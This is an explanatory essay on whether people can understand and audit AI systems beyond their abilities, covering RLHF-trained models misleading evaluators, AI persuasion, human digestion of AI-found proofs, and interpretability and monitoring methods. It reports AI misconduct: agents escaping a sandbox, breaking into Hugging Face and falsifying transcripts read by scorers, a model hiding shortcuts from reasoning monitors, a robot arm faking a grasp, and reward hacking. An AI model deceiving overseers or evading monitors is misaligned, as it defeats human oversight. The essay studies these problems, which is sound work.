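Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two ways of rewarding a model for answering questions and writing programs. With an imperfect reward of the kind developers use in practice, the model learned to exploit people's weaknesses and could persuade them even when it was wrong. When the model was instead rewarded only for correct answers and programs that passed every test, it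 got more answers right, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, so people often said they were unsure.

This second result matters for the argument about human limits because people didn't accept correct answers from the model, although nothing suggests that the answers were beyond them. Nobody had rewarded the model for explaining its answers well. If an AI's conclusion baffles people, it may be because its developers never trained it to explain itself.

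Models have also become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in online text conversations. The humans included 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political topics together and spent about eight hours each on paid research. The debaters changed people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems changed it by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

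The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought it had made things up, and false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

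This is limited evidence about oversight. The opinions were about policy, so someone who changed their mind was not necessarily making a mistake, and no second AI challenged the first. Most of the effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. But an overseer often has to decide on the day, as the grid engineers do when their three months run out.

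The experiment suggests that an overseer should control how fast an AI can make claims. A person can look up one claim every few minutes, but not 37 in a quarter of an hour. Carro and colleagues limited each turn of their debates to 100 words, which may partly explain why their judges coped. However, nobody has shown that slowing an AI down makes people's judgements more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only how persuasive the AI was.

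The results also suggest that overseers shouldn't rely on their own sense of having understood something. Carro and colleagues' judges became more confident after talking to a single adviser, but not more accurate. Confidence was more informative after a debate. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were then right three times in four, though only about a quarter of judgements were made with that much confidence.

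### What would show that a gap can't be bridged?

These experiments give little support to either Deutsch or McGinn. When the judges failed, it was usually for ordinary reasons. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side. The judges lost points for every extra round, so they had a reason to hurry. The people who didn't know that airlines once flew supersonic jets could have found out in a minute if Carro and colleagues had let them use the internet. More time or a search engine would have fixed these failures, so they are not evidence of cognitive closure.

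The successes don't support Deutsch much either. They show that people can judge an argument about a story they could easily have read. Elasky and colleagues' puzzles come closest to a gap in understanding, but the judges were AI models. Kenton and colleagues call it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman systems.

An experiment that separated the two views would have to remove the ordinary reasons for failure, so that a missing concept was the only one left. It might go like this:

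1. Researchers choose a subject in which an AI can solve problems that no human expert can, and in which a program can mark the answers.
2. They give volunteers all the data, ordinary computers, colleagues to work with, and the AI as a tutor.
3. After a day, a month and a year, they take the AI away and test the volunteers on new problems. They also ask them to find mistakes planted in explanations.
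4. They give the AI the same test, to make sure that it has an understanding to pass on and isn't just producing correct answers.
5. They give the same lessons to a second AI that hasn't learned the subject, to make sure that the lessons are good enough to learn from.

If the volunteers still had the AI, they could simply repeat what it told them. The planted mistakes test whether they can use the new concept to notice that something is wrong, which an overseer needs to be able to do.

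If the volunteers' scores kept rising, even slowly, that would support Deutsch, at least for this subject. If instead the second AI learned quickly while every group of people was still guessing after a year, that would be the first direct evidence that people lack something other than information, time or a good teacher. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the lessons might suit AI systems better than people, and Deutsch could say that a year was too short or that the volunteers weren't interested enough. People might also learn to judge debates about the subject accurately but still fail the test on their own. They could then check the AI's claims without understanding them.

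The experiment couldn't test McGinn's main example, because nobody has verified answers about how the brain produces consciousness. It would be more useful to overseers, who could measure how much people had learned by the time a decision was due.

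## Have people been able to understand what AI has discovered?

Nobody has yet given people a year to learn a subject that only an AI understands. But people have tried to understand discoveries that AI systems made in chess, Go and mathematics, which is a rougher version of the same test.

### Chess and Go

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have developed ideas that people had never had. It also arrived at many familiar ones. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether simple formulas could detect human chess concepts in its neural network's activity, and often they could.

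Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The study worked roughly like this:

1. The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for patterns of activity in its network that were consistently stronger in the chosen lines, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.
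2. They discarded patterns that human games captured as well as AlphaZero's own games did, since people probably knew those already.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. They kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version with new positions of the same kind.
4. Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

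All four players improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each player saw only a dozen or so puzzles in each round, so the smallest of these gains is about one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could have learned to predict its moves without knowing why they were good. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

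The third step makes the study less informative about human limits, because the grandmasters never saw concepts that were too hard for the weaker program to learn. The results therefore suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but don't show how many. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason for doubt. They studied another program that plays at grandmaster level, and could identify human concepts in the early layers of its network with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Those layers may represent concepts that people don't have, or familiar ones in a form that this test can't detect.

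There is much more evidence about Go, where Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement must come from memorised openings, but it would be surprising if memory explained all of it, because a player who has only memorised moves is lost once the opponent does something unexpected.

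People have also learned to beat the programs. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had discovered. Pelrine played without a computer's help, so he had understood the weakness well enough to exploit it himself.

### An algorithm that people improved

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody found a much faster one. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³ steps by the usual methods. Many computer scientists assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

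Claude found an algorithm that lowers both exponents, to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). The practical saving is negligible, because n² is less than 2 per cent larger than n¹·⁹⁹⁹² for a billion numbers and the new algorithm has enormous overheads. The result matters because it disproves the assumptions that 3SUM has no truly subquadratic algorithm and that APSP has no truly subcubic one.

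The main idea is fairly easy to describe. Both problems reduce to multiplying two large tables of numbers to find only some entries of the answer. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a method that finds all the entries by repeatedly splitting the multiplication into smaller ones, which form the branches of a tree. Claude's algorithm skips every branch that would contribute only to unwanted entries. Proving that few branches remain is the hard part.

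Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other formulas and failed. After Claude succeeded, they worked to understand its algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They wrote the central part for readers with no background in the area and left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated.

About six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that replaces the table multiplication with simple tricks of adding and subtracting. The whole solution takes about five pages. Finding another way to reach a result shows more understanding than agreeing with each step of a proof, because it requires knowing which parts of the original were essential.

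This is a good example of people coming to understand an AI's discovery, but the discovery was close to what they already knew. The algorithm relies on techniques from the 1980s and on connections between problems that Vassilevska Williams had helped to discover.

### From five pages to 17 million lines

In December 2026 Anthropic published another of Claude's discoveries, which settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation keeps at least one line in place, which lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar is always true in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Claude constructed a transformation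 for which this is false.

The paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the checking project Go Check Yourself, researchers at Anthropic read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Mathematicians had looked for an answer for decades, so the argument seems to have been very hard to find but not especially hard to follow. The proof is too recent for anyone to have published a simpler version.

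Terence Tao calls the work of turning such a proof into an explanation "digestion", and has tried it on several AI discoveries. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explained a counterexample to a claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, about two days after the counterexample appeared. He had less success with a counterexample to the HRT conjecture, which concerns combining copies of a signal shifted in time and pitch, and called his post *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026).

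The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to understand. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, and implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge had also tried to produce an English version, which came to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

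This proof is the closest real counterpart to the grid engineers' ten-million-step argument. Volunteers had checked it within a day, but nobody had followed it. That day Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The first, about the equations for a fluid without friction, was readable. The second, about fluids with friction, had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann hypothesis proof was the least digested.

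Mathematicians made progress quickly, with a lot of help from AI. Michael Rubinstein describes this progress in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Two days after the release, he had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, which shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality about prime numbers. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen further claims but doesn't prove them, so readers have to take them from the Lean code.

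Three days later, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and the other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. At about a thousand lines of Lean a page, as in Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP, the longer edition would fill roughly 290 pages, a reasonable length for a difficult proof. So most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, and the proof's length was a poor guide to how hard its ideas were.

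The ideas may still be very hard. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two demanding areas of mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct it for themselves. That would not be unusual even for a proof written by a person. Experts needed about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

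### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a genius, an AI or a random number generator.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives their answers for this proof:

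1. **Does the formal statement match the one people care about?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely looks like it?** Two separate programs confirmed that the statements were identical.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

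The last question seems less far-fetched than it used to. Aaronson points out that past bugs in the kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could almost certainly exploit such a bug. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs. He hasn't seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. According to Aaronson, mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that had one.

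The first and third questions matter more for oversight. Suppose someone changed the definition of the zeta function so that it never equalled zero. The Riemann hypothesis would then be trivially true, because it would be about zeros that didn't exist, and a checker would accept a one-line proof. Only a person who knows what the hypothesis is supposed to mean could object. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gives the same reason why experts still have to look at the theorem itself.

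This was relatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since the statement is short and mathematicians have known it since 1859. The grid engineers would have to write their own statement of "the software is safe", because they would have no library to take it from.

A proof checker also doesn't check the explanation that comes with a proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the written argument in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the accompanying Lean proof. Someone who read the argument and learned that a computer had approved the Lean proof could wrongly conclude that it had approved what they read. An engineer who relied on a readable summary of a machine-checked safety argument could make the same mistake.

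A checker makes it much safer to let an AI rewrite a proof. Nobody had to trust Sernau or Claude to shorten the Riemann proof correctly, because six checkers confirmed that the new version proved exactly the same statements.

### Does an unread proof give knowledge?

Philosophers were arguing about this question long before AI could prove theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, and a computer checked them in about 1,200 hours.

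The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be "surveyable", meaning that a person can go through it and confirm it. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem is relying on a kind of experiment, and so knows it the way physicists know things, not the way mathematicians usually do.

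Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a genius called Simon. At first they can follow his proofs. Later the proofs become too long, and Simon just reports that he has checked them. The Martians trust him so much that they start to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

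An AI that announced theorems without proofs would be much like Simon. A Lean proof is different because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People do have to trust the programs that check it, but they can read the code, test the programs on false proofs and compare their results. Rubinstein ran the original Riemann proof through two independently written kernels, and other people repeated the checks on their own machines.

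Tymoczko is right that this is partly an experiment, since all of the computers could in principle go wrong. But people also make mistakes when they read, so a proof they can survey isn't always more reliable than one they can't. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

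A checked but unread proof seems to give people knowledge that a theorem is true, provided they understand what the theorem says. They can also use the theorem in other work. Many results in number theory assume a version of the Riemann hypothesis, and a checked proof of that version would let mathematicians drop the assumption without knowing why it holds.

But the proof gives them very little understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that few people had really doubted the four-colour theorem. They were unhappy because they wanted to understand why it was true. Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston's main question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems.

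De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two kinds of proof in *After Math*. A "logical" proof is one that a machine can check. An "intelligible" proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. They think a solution needs both, so in their view OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not clearly a solution.

That standard is sensible for mathematics, where the main purpose of a famous problem is to produce new ideas, but it is stricter than the grid operator needs.

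### Solving problems as a proxy

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

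The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify it until it was suitable for a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or a clear account of what is new. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy a rich source of ideas.

A week earlier, Tao (2026) had described how this might happen, warning on Mastodon that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already have good methods for simulating fluids, so the problem matters mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it. If people stop working on a problem because they know the answer, they may never develop the understanding they would have needed to find it.

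Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His response appears in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even about what counts as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took people decades and thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces.

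The discoveries of 2026 give some support to both sides. Within weeks, computer scientists did for 3SUM what the medallists want. The fluid equations took more effort. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks reworking AI-written arguments about them into an acceptable form, and Tao (2026) learned some of the key ideas when Buckmaster explained them over the phone. This kind of work currently brings little credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs.

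The medallists' worry also applies to oversight. A company that had to show that its staff understood an AI's research might once have pointed to the problems the staff had solved. If the AI solved those problems, the solutions are little evidence that the staff understand the research.

### The discoveries people have not explained

The discoveries that experts manage to explain are the ones people tend to hear about, so they may make AI's discoveries seem better understood than they are. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. Torres reports that a month later nobody had run the full set of Lean checks on many of them, let alone explained them. Experts probably choose to work on results that look both interesting and manageable.

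The Riemann proof is less affected by this bias, because Alpöge released it even though nobody could read it. It may be the best test so far. If number theorists understand it in a few years, it will be another example of people catching up slowly. If they can follow every line of the shorter version and still can't say why the hypothesis is true, the proof may have no good explanation, or it may have one that people can't grasp, and it would be difficult to tell which.

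None of these cases shows people failing because they lacked a concept, but they are a weak test of McGinn's view. Language models learn from human mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 seem to build largely on concepts people already had. AlphaZero's ideas are a better test because it trained without human games, but only four people have tried to learn them, and only after a filter had removed the least teachable ones.

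Mistakes are also unusually easy to correct when learning mathematics. If an AI explains a proof wrongly, a careful reader can find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the formal version. Chess and Go players can test a new idea by playing it. Mathematicians have no deadline either, and the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. The grid engineers have few of these advantages. They could still learn a lot from the AI that wrote the software, but they would have fewer ways to notice if it misled them.

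## How can an AI system be audited when its reasoning cannot be followed?

Mathematicians can wait years to understand a proof, but the grid operator has three months to approve or refuse its new control software. Paul Christiano described this kind of choice in a 2018 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, Christiano said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

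Refusing such plans would be easier if nobody else approved them. Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only cause of the problem, because without it people could go as slowly as they needed to. He then qualified this, guessing that perhaps a third of the problem would remain because most people want the benefits of new technology soon.

An audit examines the AI system itself, whereas debates and interactive proofs test the system's argument. An audit may therefore give the engineers some evidence even if they can't follow the argument. In particular, they would like to know whether the AI has detected a danger that its argument doesn't mention.

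### The vault and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors and other machinery. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses one that leaves the diamond in view. But a plan that let a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens would look just as good on camera.

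OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball (Neyman, 2023, *Heuristic Arguments*).

An AI that can predict what the cameras will show probably has some internal record of the photograph. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, calls this "latent knowledge". The obvious way to get at it is to train the AI to answer questions:

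1. Engineers stage many cases in which they know whether the diamond is still in the vault.
2. They add a "reporter" to the AI, which reads its internal activity and answers the question "Is the diamond there?"
3. They reward the reporter whenever its answer matches theirs.
4. They then ask it about plans that they can't judge for themselves.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal activity implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both get full marks on every case the engineers judged correctly, and the human simulator does slightly better if a few staged cases fooled them. The two give different answers only when people would be wrong. The engineers need the reporter most in those cases, but they can't train it on them because they don't know the right answers.

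Christiano and his co-authors consider many possible solutions and try to imagine how each could fail. For example, AI assistants could teach the engineers enough to judge harder cases, but the AI being trained might learn facts about the world faster than people can. The AI also might not represent the world in terms of objects like diamonds. Then nothing inside it would neatly match a question about diamonds, just as nothing in a simulation of every atom in a room is labeled "Alice".

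The question is still much easier to understand than the AI's reasoning. An AI might work out that a grid will fail by using a concept that no human can form, but the engineers would understand the answer to "Will this software cause a blackout?" An honest reporter would therefore be very useful even if McGinn is right about human limits, but it is difficult to know whether the reporter is honest.

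### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. An auditor, or another program, can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble without following every calculation. If the AI that designed the grid software had written "the regulator won't check the data on trees", any engineer would see the problem.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

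Investigators from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

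Developers can also accidentally teach a model to hide its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by not mentioning them. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

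That policy removes one reason for a model to hide its reasoning, but more capable models may also have less need to write it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, auditors will have less written reasoning to check on the problems where they most need help.

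### Translating internal activity

A language model's answers depend on long lists of numbers called activations, which it computes whether or not it writes out any reasoning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. For years, many of them believed that neurons, the units that produce activations, often responded to several unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars.

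Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem to have started out detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

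Cammarata divides the activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into a positive half and a negative half, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

Other researchers are more cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers could know what each neuron does and still understand little of what billions of them do together.

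The number of neurons an auditor would have to consider also grows with model size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested models with all but the most active neurons switched off at each word or part of a word. In one model, keeping only about 8 per cent of the tested neurons made predictions just 2.9 per cent worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit on lost accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

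Complexity theory gives another reason not to expect exact explanations of every network. Suppose a network reads 40 on/off sensors, and an auditor claims that the readings of eight of them guarantee the verdict "safe" whatever the other 32 show. Trying every case would take 2³² runs, or about 4.3 billion. A single exception would refute the claim, but there may be no short way to confirm it. A network can encode any logical formula, so checking such claims is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true (the tautology problem). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the smallest group of inputs that guarantees a verdict is probably harder still. These results concern worst cases, and a trained network may have structure that makes it easier to explain.

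Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious for practical reasons too. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a model's activations directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a model together. The first copy describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these translations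 revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

This doesn't depend on people labelling the right answers, which is an advantage over the vault's reporter. But the training rewards descriptions that inform the second copy, whether or not they are true in the ordinary sense of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. Lindsey says that tools of this kind already help Anthropic monitor its models but aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

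Simpler tools look for one thing at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors trained to recognise an internal signal that appears when a model games its scoring. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Those neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than detectors trained on labelled examples.

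These tools are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that he hopes to demonstrate misalignment this way, "but failure to do so tells us little". If a translation read "this design fails if two lines trip together", the grid engineers would have an excellent reason to refuse the software, but even a thousand harmless translations would be a weak reason to approve it.

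Auditors might also train a separate AI to answer their questions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one model on many experiments on another, so that people could ask it, for instance, whether the other model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. Its developers would reward it on tasks where they can verify the answer. They would then have to hope it was equally accurate where they couldn't, which is the same problem as with the vault's reporter.

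### Explanations that no person has to read

The Alignment Research Center is trying to remove the need for a human to read explanations of a network. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a mathematical kind of explanation that a computer could find and use by itself. People would decide what they wanted to know about a network, and the computer would work out the answer from the network's structure.

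ARC thinks formal proof is too strict for this purpose. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including ways that make no real difference. In a "heuristic explanation", researchers instead assume that things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but someone who treats the digits as random will guess one in ten. If researchers later find more structure, they revise the guess.

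A computer also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes measuring how surprising something remains once we have the explanation, and adding the cost of the explanation itself. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of a single coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

1. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits.
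2. The last component outputs "true" if either of its two inputs is true, which happens in three cases out of four. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, or about 107 in total.
3. A closer look shows that half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half. The last component therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. This explanation costs 23 bits and leaves no surprise at all.

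The best explanation here is a proof, but it doesn't have to be. A program could search for the explanation with the lowest total, and that explanation wouldn't need to be intuitive to anyone.

The main use would be to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. A million random tests would miss this 99.9 per cent of the time, but a model that answered a billion questions a day would fail about once a day. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to calculate such rates from a model's internal structure before it has ever failed, and then train the model until the estimate is low enough.

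ARC is still far from this goal. It can estimate the average output of simple networks with random settings more efficiently than by running them on samples. But Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that nobody can yet use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works, instead of test runs, to predict how often it will solve a simple type of mathematics problem.

Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising patterns. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, and he puts this at less than 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

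The first bet resembles Deutsch's optimism, but Deutsch thinks people can understand any explanation, whereas ARC only needs a computer to be able to use it, even if it has a trillion parts. The Pythagorean triples result, whose only known explanation is an enormous search, need not be a counterexample, because ARC is looking for approximate predictions and wouldn't need to explain why the limit is exactly 7,824.

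People would still have to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to estimate its probability. They would also have to trust the estimate, which is harder than trusting a proof checker. A heuristic explanation can be wrong, and training a model to lower its estimated risk could favour models whose dangers the estimate misses. Winer accepts that the estimates would need to remain reliable under such training.

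### Testing by results

People can also ignore how an AI works and look at what it does. To approve the particle accelerator this way, they would only need to recognise whether it worked. But somebody has to design and mark the tests, which gets harder as AI improves.

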